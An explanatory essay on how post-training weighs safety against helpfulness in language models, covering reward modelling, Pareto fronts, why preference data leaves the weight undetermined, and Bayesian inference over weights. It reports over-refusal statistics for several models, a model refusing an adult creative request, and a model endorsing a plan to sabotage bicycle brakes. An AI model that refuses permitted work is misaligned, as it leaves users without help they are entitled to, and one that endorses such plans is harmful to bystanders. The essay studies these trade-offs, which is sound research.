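# Representing Uncertainty over the Trade-off between Safety and Helpfulness in Training

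## What the weight between safety and helpfulness does in training

An AI assistant starts as a language model trained to predict text in a very large body of writing. In post-training, developers then train it to give the kind of answers they want, and most want answers that are both helpful and safe. Helpfulness is how well a response does what the user asked for. Safety, which older papers usually call harmlessness, is how well it avoids contributing to harm. The two goals don't conflict on most prompts, such as a request for a lentil soup recipe, but they do on borderline ones. If someone asks which household cleaners are dangerous to mix, a full answer helps a worried parent but also the rare person who wants to hurt someone, while a refusal leaves the parent without an answer.

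Developers have to decide how much safety and helpfulness each count in training. The simplest way is to choose a weight w between 0 and 1, so that safety counts for w and helpfulness for 1 − w. Training requires a value for w, but often nobody has good grounds for choosing one.

### From comparisons to a combined reward

The training data is mostly comparisons, in which a labeller (a person or another AI model) sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained assistants on human comparisons of this sort in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a follow-up paper, reports that the helpfulness and harmlessness data came from separate tasks. Crowdworkers judged which response was more helpful in one task, and in the other they tried to provoke the model into harmful answers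 and judged the results for harmlessness. The proportions in which the developer mixes the two datasets partly set the weight between safety and helpfulness, even though nobody has to write down a w.

A comparison is not yet a score, and training needs scores. The bridge is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how choices arise: the chance that a labeller prefers response y₁ to response y₂ depends only on the difference between their scores,

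P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. To train a reward model, developers take a neural network that outputs a score for any prompt and response, and adjust its parameters to make the labellers' choices in the dataset as probable as possible. Score gaps therefore end up larger for qualities on which labellers nearly always agree than for those on which they waver. This changes the effect of the weight w, which depends on the scales of the two scores it combines. If safety scores come out on twice as wide a scale as helpfulness scores, a nominal w of 0.5 acts like 0.67.

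With one reward model for safety, s, and one for helpfulness, h, the combined reward of a response y to a prompt x is

r_w(x, y) = w·s(x, y) + (1 − w)·h(x, y).

Reinforcement learning then does the training proper. The model produces responses, the reward models score them, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters so that high-scoring responses become more probable. In this setting the language model goes by the name of policy, written π, because it is a rule that assigns probabilities to responses. Left alone, a policy will drift towards odd text that happens to score well, so developers charge it for moving away from the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it stood before this stage. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write the goal as maximising the average of

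r_w(x, y) − β·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, which gives the KL penalty its name, and β sets the size of the penalty. Bai and colleagues found that the gain in reward was roughly proportional to the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain took about four times the divergence.

The best policy has an exact formula: each response's original probability is multiplied by exp(r_w / β), and the results are rescaled to sum to one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which several experiments below rely on, uses this formula to train the policy directly from comparisons, without a separate reward model.

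### Three answers to one borderline prompt

An invented example makes the role of w concrete. A borderline prompt has three possible responses, with safety and helpfulness scores between 0 and 1:

- A, a refusal: safety 1.0, helpfulness 0.1
- B, a limited answer: safety 0.8, helpfulness 0.6
- C, a full answer: safety 0.2, helpfulness 1.0

The combined rewards are 0.1 + 0.9w for A, 0.6 + 0.2w for B and 1 − 0.8w for C. Setting them equal in pairs shows that C has the highest combined reward for w below 0.4, B for w between 0.4 and 5/7 (about 0.71), and A for w above 5/7. The right half of the table adds the KL penalty, with β = 0.1 and a reference model that gives each response a probability of 1/3.

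| w | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.3% | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 14% | 63% | 23% |
| 0.8 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.36 | 64% | 35% | 1% |

If the model always gives the top-scoring response, uncertainty about the weight matters only when the plausible values fall on both sides of a threshold. A developer unsure whether to use 0.45 or 0.65 doesn't need to decide, because B scores highest at both weights. The choice between 0.35 and 0.45 does matter, because it determines whether the user gets the full answer. The KL penalty turns these thresholds into gradual shifts, and a large β can leave the weight with almost no effect. With β = 1 and w = 0.5, the probabilities of A, B and C are 31%, 36% and 33%, hardly different from their starting values.

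### Which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. Policies that no other policy dominates are Pareto optimal, and together they form the Pareto front. A, B and C are all Pareto optimal, because each safer option is less helpful. A response with scores (0.7, 0.5) would not be, since B is better on both objectives.

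Varying w from 0 to 1 may not reach every point on the front. For example, if D, a weaker limited answer with scores (0.5, 0.5), replaces B, then D is still Pareto optimal because the refusal is less helpful and the full answer is less safe. But D's combined reward is 0.5 at every weight, and either A or C always scores at least 0.57, so no w selects D. On a plot of the two scores, D lies in a dent in the front, and a weighted sum finds only points that a straight line can touch from outside. *Metanetworks as Regulatory Operators* (2025), a paper on networks that edit other networks, describes the same limitation for concave regions generally. How much it matters in practice is less clear. In a bias-mitigation experiment in that paper, a search method without the limitation produced a front much like the weighted sum's.

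*Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proves that weighted sums can miss Pareto-optimal policies when each policy must always act the same way, but reach all of them when policies may randomise. In the example, a policy that gives C five times in eight and A the other three averages 0.5 on safety and about 0.66 on helpfulness. This policy dominates D, so D is no longer on the Pareto front and the weighted sum misses nothing. The mixture may still be undesirable, because it gives the full answer more than half the time and an average safety of 0.5 hides that.

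Mixing policies also creates ties. With only A, C and D available, A and C tie at w = 9/17 (about 0.53), as does every mixture of them, so the weight doesn't determine which mixture to use. Qiu and colleagues prefer the Chebyshev rule (which they spell Tchebycheff). It multiplies a policy's shortfall from the best available score on each objective by that objective's weight, then picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Among A, C and D at equal weights, it picks D, which falls short by 0.5 on each objective, while A falls short by 0.9 on helpfulness and C by 0.8 on safety.

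*SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that, under some technical conditions, the KL penalty removes the ties, so each weight has exactly one best policy, and sweeping the weight covers the whole front. The front here is the one for scores after subtracting the penalty from each. Equal steps in the weight do not give equal steps along the front, however. In the table above, moving w from 0.2 to 0.5 raises average safety from 0.27 to 0.69, but moving it from 0.5 to 0.8 raises safety only to 0.92. *SURF* corrects for this by measuring distance along the front and choosing weights that give equal steps in distance. The unevenness also affects how to express ignorance, because treating every w as equally likely is not the same as treating every behaviour on the front as equally likely.

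*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes the safe-completion training that OpenAI used for GPT-5, which multiplies the two scores instead of adding them. The reward is h·s, so a clearly unsafe response gets a reward of zero however helpful it is. For the three responses above, the products are 0.10, 0.48 and 0.20, so B comes out well ahead without any w. Multiplying still involves a judgement about relative importance, because doubling helpfulness exactly makes up for halving safety. A developer who finds that too lenient could square the safety score, and the exponent would then act as a weight. Other developers replace the weight with a minimum level of safety.

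### The trade-off in trained models

None of this would matter much if good training could raise safety and helpfulness together. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (Plaut, 2026) tests this most directly. It studies agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems and medical records, and mostly uses ordinary requests that carry some risk. In one task, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin for a patient without naming the dose. Before safety training, a small Qwen model guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the record, scoring 1 out of 3 for safety and 3 out of 3 for helpfulness. After safety training, it asked what the dose should be and scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness.

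The tasks come from ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools and another grades the agent separately on safety and helpfulness. Plaut ran 27 models on every task and turned the resulting 3,888 transcripts into comparisons. He then used DPO to train four open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) in five ways: on safety alone, on helpfulness alone, on safety then helpfulness, on helpfulness then safety, and on both at once using the average of the two scores, which is equivalent to a weight of 0.5. He kept half the tasks out of training for the final test, and used a different AI judge to grade each model than the one whose scores had trained it.

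On average, models kept 84% of their gain in safety, measured against models with helpfulness training only, after a later round of helpfulness training. For Llama 3.1 8B under the weaker of two KL penalties, average safety was about 1.5 after helpfulness training alone, 2.46 after safety training alone, and 2.39 after safety and then helpfulness training. Helpfulness in the same three cases was 1.95, 1.11 and 1.20. Across all configurations, changes in safety and changes in helpfulness fell near a single downward line, which accounts for 77% of the variation (R² = 0.77). Training on both at once gave another point on that line.

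The line is surprising because the two scores were almost unrelated in the training transcripts (R² of 0.01). Some transcripts scored well on both, typically because the agent gathered information before acting, so a high score on one measure doesn't require a low score on the other. The trade-off arose in training, and the experiment doesn't establish why. Training for both qualities together may have done no better because it used less data, with 2,093 comparisons under one judge and 3,580 under the other, while each of the other training sets had more than 10,000. Plaut also tested only DPO, on one benchmark, and none of the four models was near the state of the art.

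*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), a much larger audit, seems to point the other way. It tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (r = −0.032) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it complied with harmful ones. On a benchmark of borderline prompts, Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.80% of the harmless ones and complied with 0.16% of the harmful ones. Llama-3-8B did worse on both, at 11.12% and 0.30%.

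I think the two findings are compatible.

A model must trade safety against helpfulness only if it is already on the Pareto front, and a comparison across developers mixes models on the front with models well inside it, such as Llama-3-8B here. Plaut's line instead describes where a given model moves from a given starting point. Even among models that do not dominate each other, a small gain on one measure can come with a much larger loss on the other. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26% of harmless prompts, about half a percentage point better than Qwen, but complied with 29.71% of harmful ones.

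The training method can also move the front. Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model that differed only in safety training. The first was taught when to refuse, and the second was trained on the product reward. The second was safer on prompts with both innocent and harmful uses, about as safe on the rest, and more helpful when its answers were safe.

Published examples of how the weight changes a model's responses are harder to find. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give two from Qwen3-4B, which they trained on separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Their weight multiplies each objective's training loss, whereas w above multiplies its score, but it has a similar role. When asked for a sexually explicit scene between two adults, the model with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 refused in one sentence. The model with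 a weight of 0.5 also declined, but offered to help with a romantic scene built on character and atmosphere. The other prompt came from someone who had accidentally kicked a classmate and pretended nothing had happened. Both models advised apologizing, listening and being more careful in future, and their responses differed mainly in tone. Two hand-picked prompts are weak evidence, but they fit the arithmetic of the three responses, where the weight matters on borderline prompts and has little effect elsewhere.

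An example in the same paper suggests that a given weight can produce different levels of safety under different training methods. Chen and colleagues trained a small Gemma model in three ways, each time with a harmlessness weight of 0.2, and gave each version a message from a user who planned to break someone's bicycle brakes. One version replied that this sounded like a great plan. Another advised against it because the user could get into trouble. The third, trained with the paper's own method, which adjusts each training step when the two objectives conflict, told the user not to do it and said it was illegal.

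### Uncertain scores, uncertain weights and divided labellers

A developer who doesn't know what to do with the borderline prompt may be missing quite different things.

The scores may be uncertain, perhaps because the reward model was trained on few prompts like this one, and B's safety score of 0.8 may be a guess. If the true score is 0.6, B has the highest combined reward only for w between 0.5 and about 0.56. If it is 0.5, B doesn't have the highest combined reward for any w. More comparisons on similar prompts will reduce this uncertainty.

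The scores may instead be exact and the weight unknown. Everyone accepts the three pairs of numbers, but w could be 0.3 or 0.6. More comparisons on safety alone and on helpfulness alone won't help determine w, because a labeller who judges one quality at a time never trades it against the other. Even comparisons that do involve a trade-off can leave the weight undetermined.

Labellers may also disagree about w. Suppose half of them judge as if w were 0.3 and half as if it were 0.8. The low-weight half picks C over B and the high-weight half picks B over C, so the labels split 50–50. A Bradley-Terry reward model then gives B and C equal scores, exactly as it would if every labeller were indifferent. Collecting a million more labels would make the 50% estimate very precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

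Real datasets mix all three, which makes them easy to confuse. Disagreement between AI judges gives some evidence of the part that more data won't remove. Plaut had two AI judges grade the same transcripts, and one gave lower average safety scores than the other to all but one of the 28 model configurations he lists. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, got 1.58 from one judge and 0.98 from the other. Al Hasan and Biswas found that their two judges agreed closely on over-refusal and much less on harmful compliance. These results show that a gap between judges can persist through thousands of examples, but they are weak evidence about people, because a steady gap could come from one judge's error rather than a difference in values.

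Some researchers doubt that there is a single correct weight. Zhou and colleagues observe that groups rank the objectives differently, so the best model depends on whom it is for, and they train a range of models for different groups to choose from. A distribution with 30% on w = 0.3 and 70% on w = 0.8 can describe either one developer's doubt about a single right weight or a population in which 30% of people hold the lower weight. If there is one right weight, informative new data should pull the distribution towards it. If the population is divided, the data will make the estimate of each group's share more precise, but the distribution will still include both weights.

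## Why preference data can leave the weight undetermined

More data improves an estimate only if the data depends on the thing being estimated. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable when unlimited data of the same kind would determine it. The relative weight of safety and helpfulness often isn't identifiable, for several reasons that can hold at once.

### Labels that judge one quality at a time

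Separate labelling tasks for helpfulness and harmlessness, like those of Bai and colleagues, yield no labels that trade one quality against the other. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-probability of all the labels is

Σ log σ(h(y₁) − h(y₂)) over the helpfulness pairs + Σ log σ(s(y₁) − s(y₂)) over the safety pairs,

where y₁ is the response that the labeller judged more helpful or less harmful. The weight w appears nowhere in this sum, so every value of w fits the labels equally well. Labelling the same pair for both qualities doesn't help. *Safe RLHF* (2023), which collects such double labels, gives an example in which one response is more helpful and the other more harmless. Both labels can be correct without settling which response the model should give.

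The labels don't fully determine the scores either. Only differences between scores enter the sum, so adding 5 to the safety score of every response to a prompt doesn't change that sum. If the developer combines the scores in a weighted sum, the shift is harmless because it raises every response's combined reward equally, so the best policy stays the same. The shift does matter if the developer multiplies the scores or compares them with a fixed limit, since both require a meaningful zero. In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) set a zero by also labelling each response as harmful or harmless and training their safety model to give the two classes scores with opposite signs.

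The scale of the scores causes more trouble, because it reflects how consistent the labellers were. Suppose one pair of responses differs in safety as much as another pair differs in helpfulness, by the developer's own standard. If 90% of labellers pick the safer response, the fitted gap in safety scores is log(0.9/0.1) = 2.20. If only 60% pick the more helpful one, the fitted gap in helpfulness scores is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. At w = 0.5, the safety gap has more than five times the influence of the helpfulness gap, as if the developer had chosen w = 0.84 with scores on equal scales. If the percentages were swapped, w = 0.5 would be equivalent to w = 0.16 on equal scales.

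How consistently people prefer one response to another is a poor measure of how much the difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, point out that nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling error to the same response with it, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerous advice. The Bradley-Terry model therefore gives both improvements about the same value. Rescaling the two scores to have the same spread wouldn't fix this, because the spread depends on which responses are in the dataset. Bai and colleagues found that score gaps from their helpfulness-only models predicted very well how often people chose each response, but a model can predict choices accurately without measuring how much they matter.

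Economists have long faced this difficulty. *Preference Identification* (Chambers, Echenique and Lambert, 2018) gives conditions under which enough choices between pairs of alternatives reveal a person's whole ranking, and shows that the utility function behind the ranking is harder to identify. The weight between safety and helpfulness depends on how far apart the alternatives are on each measure, so ranking them by safety and by helpfulness is not enough to set it.

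### Pooled labels and the Borda count

Some developers pool the comparisons and train one reward model instead of keeping two scores, so the single score must imply some trade-off. The model's inputs don't include which quality each labeller was judging or who the labeller was. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and work out what the reward model learns without it.

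Their example is a chatbot that advises high school students on college admissions. Its users say whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose, to use invented values, that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, and that it is worth +10 to each of the other 20%. The expected utility of showing it, averaged over all users, is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot does more good by showing it. But users prefer not to see the information in four out of five comparisons, so the reward model gives it the lower score.

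Theorem 3.1 of the paper shows that, in general, a reward model trained on pooled comparisons ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average rate of wins against the others. When training can't improve the fit any further, each response's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, apart from a small correction that keeps scores from growing too large. Since the predicted number rises with the response's score, responses with more wins get higher scores. How much anyone gained or lost from a response affects its ranking only through those wins. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons, an equal chance of drawing every pair, and a reward model flexible enough to give each response any score.

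For the borderline prompt about household cleaners, labellers who judge safety rank the refusal A first, the limited answer B second and the full answer C last. Labellers who judge helpfulness rank them in reverse. If nobody makes mistakes and half the labels are about safety, each response wins half of its comparisons, so by the theorem all three get the same score. A comes first if 60% of the labels are about safety, and C comes first if 40% are. Without mistakes, B never comes first, although the weighted sum prefers it for every w between 0.4 and 0.71. But if labellers err often, and more often when the gap between two responses is small, the win rates partly reflect the size of the gaps, and B can come first at an even mix.

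Theorem 3.4 shows that no algorithm can recover expected utility from the same comparisons in every case. If the value to low-income users in the grant example falls from +10 to +2, the expected utility becomes 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4, so the chatbot should now leave the information out. But every user still makes the same choices. Any method that uses only the comparisons must therefore give the same answer in both cases, and so gets one of them wrong.

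A reward model can misrank options even when every majority preference agrees with their expected utilities. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct three options, called X, Y and Z here, whose expected utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2. X beats Y in 60% of comparisons and Z in 60%, while Y beats Z in 90%. The reward model puts Y first because Y's Borda count is 0.60 and X's is only 0.57 (counting a comparison with itself as half a win).

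DPO has the same weakness. In an example from *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), two groups of equal size value two responses differently. One group values response A at 6 and response B at 1, and the other values A at 3 and B at 9. B has the higher average, and DPO ranks it first. When the data also includes a response C, which both groups value at 2, the Borda counts of A and B become 0.62 and 0.55, and DPO ranks A above B. The trade-off that a model learns from pooled labels can therefore depend on which other responses the developer included.

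Pooling does little damage when hidden context acts like ordinary noise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the learned ranking matches expected utility if the hidden context's effects on different responses are independent and identically distributed, and a mild further condition holds. Safety and helpfulness labels don't meet this requirement on borderline prompts, because switching from the safety standard to the helpfulness standard both lowers the value of the refusal and raises the value of the full answer.

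In Anthropic's published data, though, the standard is only partly hidden, because most helpfulness prompts are innocent and most harmlessness prompts are not. When Siththaranjan and colleagues first trained on the combined data, their reward models learned to tell the prompts apart and scored each kind by its own standard. They then had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data by the opposite standard so that they could study hidden context, before testing the distributional models described later. A reward model that switches standards according to the prompt works well on clear cases, but it hasn't learned a trade-off. On a borderline prompt, its scores presumably depend on which set the prompt resembles more.

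Where the standards do mix, their proportions depend largely on the project's history. The first batch collected by Bai and colleagues had 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The second had 52,000 and 2,000, and the third had 22,000 and none. Harmlessness comparisons make up 27% of the total, which reflects the collection schedule more than any view about how much safety should count. Larger reward models were much less sensitive to the proportions, probably because they distinguish the two kinds of prompt better.

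### Inattention and default choices

Recording which standard each labeller applied would remove one kind of hidden context. The labels could still be a poor measure of how much better one answer is than another, because people overlook things. For example, half the labellers may miss a serious and dangerous error in a fluent answer.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this by changing the Bradley-Terry formula. The log-odds of choosing the first response become

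a·Δ + b.

Here Δ is how much better the first response is on full reflection, a (zero or more) is how much attention the labeller gives to the difference, and b is a default leaning, for example towards the response shown first or the one in a familiar format. Both a and b can vary from pair to pair. The formula is based on rational inattention, an economic theory in which people stop gathering information when more of it isn't worth the effort. Xing uses the formula as a simplified description and doesn't derive it in full.

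If 60% of labellers choose the first response in a pair, the log-odds are 0.41. This could come from a value gap of 0.41 that labellers see clearly (a = 1), or from a gap of 4.1 that they barely notice (a = 0.1). The first response could even be the worse one, with a gap of −1, a = 0.5 and a default of 0.91 in its favour. Xing proves that for any response values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces the observed choices exactly.

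Ruling out defaults helps only partly. If b is zero and labellers pay some attention to every pair, the majority shows which response is better but not by how much. For the household cleaners, B is 0.6 safer than C and 0.4 less helpful, so B has the higher weighted sum when w is above 0.4. If labellers notice only half of the safety difference, the fitted safety gap shrinks to 0.3 and the threshold rises to 0.57. A developer who sets w = 0.5 then gets the full answer (C) instead of the limited one (B), even though the majority chose the better response in every pair.

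A prior, a set of probabilities assigned before seeing the data, doesn't solve this problem. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each explanation by how well it predicts the labels. Explanations that predict the labels equally well therefore keep the same relative probabilities, however many labels arrive. The developer still gets an answer, but the choice among those explanations comes from the prior. More labels of the same kind only measure a·Δ + b more precisely, just as measuring a rectangle's area more precisely doesn't reveal the lengths of its sides.

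Low attention increases the number of labels needed, even when its level is known. Suppose a developer wants to learn which of two responses is better, with at most a 5% chance of error, and the gap between them is 1 in one direction or the other. With no defaults, Xing's bound implies that the developer needs at least 4 labels at full attention (a = 1) and at least 325 at a = 0.1.

Uneven attention can also produce the reversal seen with X, Y and Z. Xing gives an example with three items of true value 2, 1 and 0. The best item wins about 60% of its comparisons with each of the others, while the middle item beats the worst in about 88%, because labellers notice that difference more easily. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these comparisons ranks the middle item first. These win rates are almost the same as those that Siththaranjan and colleagues got from a population with mixed preferences,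 so someone who saw only the comparisons could not tell whether the labellers had different preferences or paid uneven attention.

Checking whether log-odds add up is a partial test for uneven attention. With equal attention and no defaults, the log-odds of X over Y plus those of Y over Z equal those of X over Z. Xing checked this on 15,001 votes between 32 language models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers. About 4.2% of the variation in log-odds failed to add up, against an average of 2.5% in simulations with chance alone (p = 0.008). No single score per model fits these votes exactly, although the misfit is small and could also come from mixing different prompts and voters. Passing the test would not rule out defaults, because a steady taste for concise answers, for instance, can produce log-odds that add up just as a real difference in quality would.

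### Several trade-offs in one population

*Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences* (Cherukuri and Lala, 2025) starts from more useful data, in which people judge outcomes overall instead of one quality at a time. Each choice follows a Bradley-Terry model whose score is a weighted sum of the objectives. If the weights differ between people, as they may, no single weight vector describes the population, so the paper aims to recover the whole set of vectors. These vectors fill a cone when drawn as arrows from the origin. With two objectives, the cone is a range of w, such as 0.3 to 0.8.

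The paper calls the cone Pareto-identifiable if an estimate exists with the following property. With probability at least 1 − δ, every direction in the estimated cone lies within an angle ε of some direction in the true one, given a number of comparisons on the order of

d·log(1/δ) / ε²,

where d is the number of objectives. For two objectives, 95% confidence and an angle of 0.1 radians (an error of about 0.05 when w is near 0.5), this comes to 600, multiplied by a constant that the theorem doesn't specify. A companion result states that no method can manage with fewer than the order of d/ε².

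The theorem assumes that the differences between outcomes are bounded and vary in all d directions, that labelling errors follow the Bradley-Terry model, and that the admissible weights form a closed, convex cone. It also assumes that each outcome's score on each objective is known, so it does not address the problem of scale.

Even if all this holds, the guarantee only ensures that estimates fall inside the true range of weights, not that they cover it. If the true range is 0.3 to 0.8, the single estimate w = 0.5 satisfies the guarantee. To recover the full range, the proof fits separate estimates to subsets of the data that cover the extremes of the cone. Someone would have to know which comparisons came from people with extreme weights, and anonymous labels don't include that information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey, reports a related argument about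 DPO by Chidambaram and colleagues, that two-way labels alone may not be enough to separate groups that differ systematically when nobody records who belongs to which.

The sample size of 600 is also doubtful. The steps of the proof, as written, give ε⁴ in the denominator instead of ε², which would raise the sample size to 60,000. However, standard theory for logistic regression does support ε² if everyone shares one weight.

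Preference data can meet the requirement that differences vary in every direction without presenting people with real trade-offs. Pairs that differ only in safety, combined with pairs that differ only in helpfulness, are enough to meet it, and a careful person picks the better response in each of these pairs whatever weight they hold. The theorem still gives a weight in this case, but only under the assumption that people make fewer mistakes about the objectives they care about more. If labellers agree 90% of the time on safety and 60% on helpfulness merely because safety is easier to judge, the estimated weight will be wrong.

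### Data that would help

The most direct remedy is to ask people to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. Ji and colleagues did this in a dataset of about 167,000 comparisons. For the same pairs of responses, they collected separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, and an overall label that weighs one against the other. They trained a single reward model on the overall labels, but such labels could also be used to estimate a weight. In the cleaning example, someone who prefers B to C must have a w above 0.4, and someone who prefers B to A must have a w below 0.71.

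Overall labels also deal with the problem of scale. A developer can measure how strongly the overall choices respond to a gap in the fitted safety score and to a gap in the fitted helpfulness score. The ratio of these two effects gives the right weight for those scores. If the safety scores were spread twice as widely, the estimated weight would halve. The most useful pairs are those in which the safer response is less helpful, but a random sample of ordinary prompts would yield few of them.

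Ji and colleagues found that models trained on the separate labels did better than models trained on the overall ones. For one of their three base models, the version trained on separate labels beat the untrained version in 94.0% of comparisons on harmlessness and 87.4% on helpfulness. The version trained on overall labels beat it in 88.6% and 84.3%. These results give little reason to avoid overall labels, because the training methods also differed. Ji and colleagues used the separate labels in a method that puts a limit on harm, and the overall labels in ordinary reinforcement learning.

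Developers can also ask labellers how much better one response is than another. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always find the developer's preferred model from choices between responses to the same prompt, because these choices don't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth a loss on another. They had five labellers state how much they would pay for the better response in each of more than 25,000 pairs, which took roughly 6–10% longer per pair than simply choosing. A labeller might value getting a complete answer instead of an error message at 6.34, and getting a slightly more informative answer at 0.13. They also prove that training finds the preferred model when there is enough of this data.

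That proof assumes that the stated amounts are accurate and that a dollar is worth the same to every labeller. But no money changed hands, and the method divides each labeller's amounts by their standard deviation, which removes any evidence that one labeller cares more overall than another. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 56% less squared error than one trained on plain choices, though some advantage is unsurprising because only the first model had seen any amounts. Ratings of preference strength may be a cheaper source that already exists. Bai and colleagues collected them from crowdworkers but used them only to drop the weakest preferences. Whitfill and Slocum would object that points on a rating scale don't measure value in equal steps.

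An even split between B and C can reflect firm and opposite views, random choices, or ties that people had to break. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous forced choices can't separate these cases, so finding out whether labellers hold different weights takes other data. Asking each person the same question twice distinguishes firm views from random choices. If the population is divided, two different people disagree half the time while each person agrees with themselves, whereas random choosers disagree with themselves as often as with others. Letting people abstain reveals the ties.

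The number of labels needed depends on how finely the developer needs to distinguish the cases. In simulations, Saravanan and colleagues could reliably tell them apart with 512 ordinary labels per pair, plus at most 64 repeated labels and 64 labels that allowed abstention. Their general guarantee requires far more, about 61,000 ordinary labels and 15,000 repeats for a single pair when the quantities lie 0.1 from the developer's cut-offs. Typical preference datasets have one label per pair, so a developer would have to combine many similar prompts.

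Response times could help with inattention. Xing analysed 31,854 choices by 25 people who judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, a task in which the true gap is known. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the time it took carried 0.035 bits, because people decided faster when the gap was large. Annotation platforms usually record these times. They may be less informative for safety judgements, where a labeller who misses a hidden danger may also decide quickly.

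## Inferring a probability distribution over weights

People's choices when weighing safety against helpfulness are evidence about the weight w, but a few dozen choices leave many values plausible. Bayesian updating combines a prior over w with these choices and rescales the results to sum to one. This gives the posterior, the probability of each value of w given the choices.

*The Missing Coefficients* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to fit language models to individual users. Its method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging (BPM), infers a user's weight vector from choices between pairs of responses, then builds a model for that user by averaging the parameters of several expert models in the inferred proportions.

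### One choice and three possible weights

BPM adds a temperature, τ, to the Bradley-Terry model, because some people choose more consistently than others. The log-odds of choosing one response over another are

(w₁d₁ + … + w_L·d_L) / τ,

where L is the number of objectives, w₁ to w_L are their weights, and d₁ to d_L are the differences between the two responses' scores. At a low temperature, a person nearly always picks the response with the higher combined reward. At a high temperature, the choices are close to random.

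In the household cleaners example, the responses are a refusal (A), a limited answer (B) and a full answer (C). Suppose w can only be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, each equally likely at first, and the temperature is 0.2. A labeller prefers B to C. B's combined reward minus C's is w − 0.4, which gives the following results.

| w | Prior | Reward of B minus reward of C | Chance of choosing B | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
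| 0.2 | 0.33 | −0.2 | 27% | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 62% | 0.35 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.4 | 88% | 0.50 |

The posterior mean is 0.60, up from 0.50. If labellers never made mistakes, this choice would rule out w = 0.2, but at this temperature a labeller with that weight would still pick B about a quarter of the time. If the labeller then prefers B to A, the probabilities become 0.22, 0.41 and 0.36, because choosing the limited answer over a refusal is evidence for a lower weight on safety.

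Some comparisons do not change the posterior. Suppose the labeller compares a response that scores 0.5 on both safety and helpfulness with one that scores 0.3 on both. The difference in combined reward is 0.2 at every w, so the probability of choosing the better response is 73% under every weight. The labeller's choice therefore multiplies all three probabilities by the same factor, which cancels when they are rescaled to sum to 1.

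Such a comparison can still help when the temperature is unknown. If people choose B over C 62% of the time, w could be 0.5 with a temperature of 0.2, or 0.8 with a temperature of 0.8. In the comparison between the 0.5 and 0.3 responses, 73% of people would choose the better one if the temperature is 0.2, and 56% if it is 0.8. Comparing B with A also separates the two explanations, because 68% would choose B under one and 48% under the other.

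### The full method

BPM handles many objectives and any weights that sum to one. It first standardises each reward by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, both calculated on a separate set of responses. For each comparison, it then divides all the score differences by the largest absolute difference, so that the largest becomes 1 or −1.

This rescaling keeps the proportions between the differences but discards their overall size. A pair of nearly identical responses therefore counts as much as a pair of very different ones, although people presumably choose less consistently when the responses are similar. BPM can still infer too high a weight for an objective because it is easy to judge.

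The prior over weight vectors is a Dirichlet distribution, the standard choice for non-negative quantities that sum to one. Shen and colleagues give every objective the same parameter, s, so each weight has a prior mean of 1/L. A value of s well below 1 puts most of the probability on vectors in which a few objectives dominate, and a large value puts most of it on nearly equal weights. For two objectives, s = 1 makes every w equally likely. Shen and colleagues set s before seeing any choices, using a rule based on how strongly the rewards are correlated. In their task with 29 objectives, s is about 0.2, which gives each weight a mean of 0.034 and a standard deviation of 0.070. The temperature has its own prior, with a median of 2.

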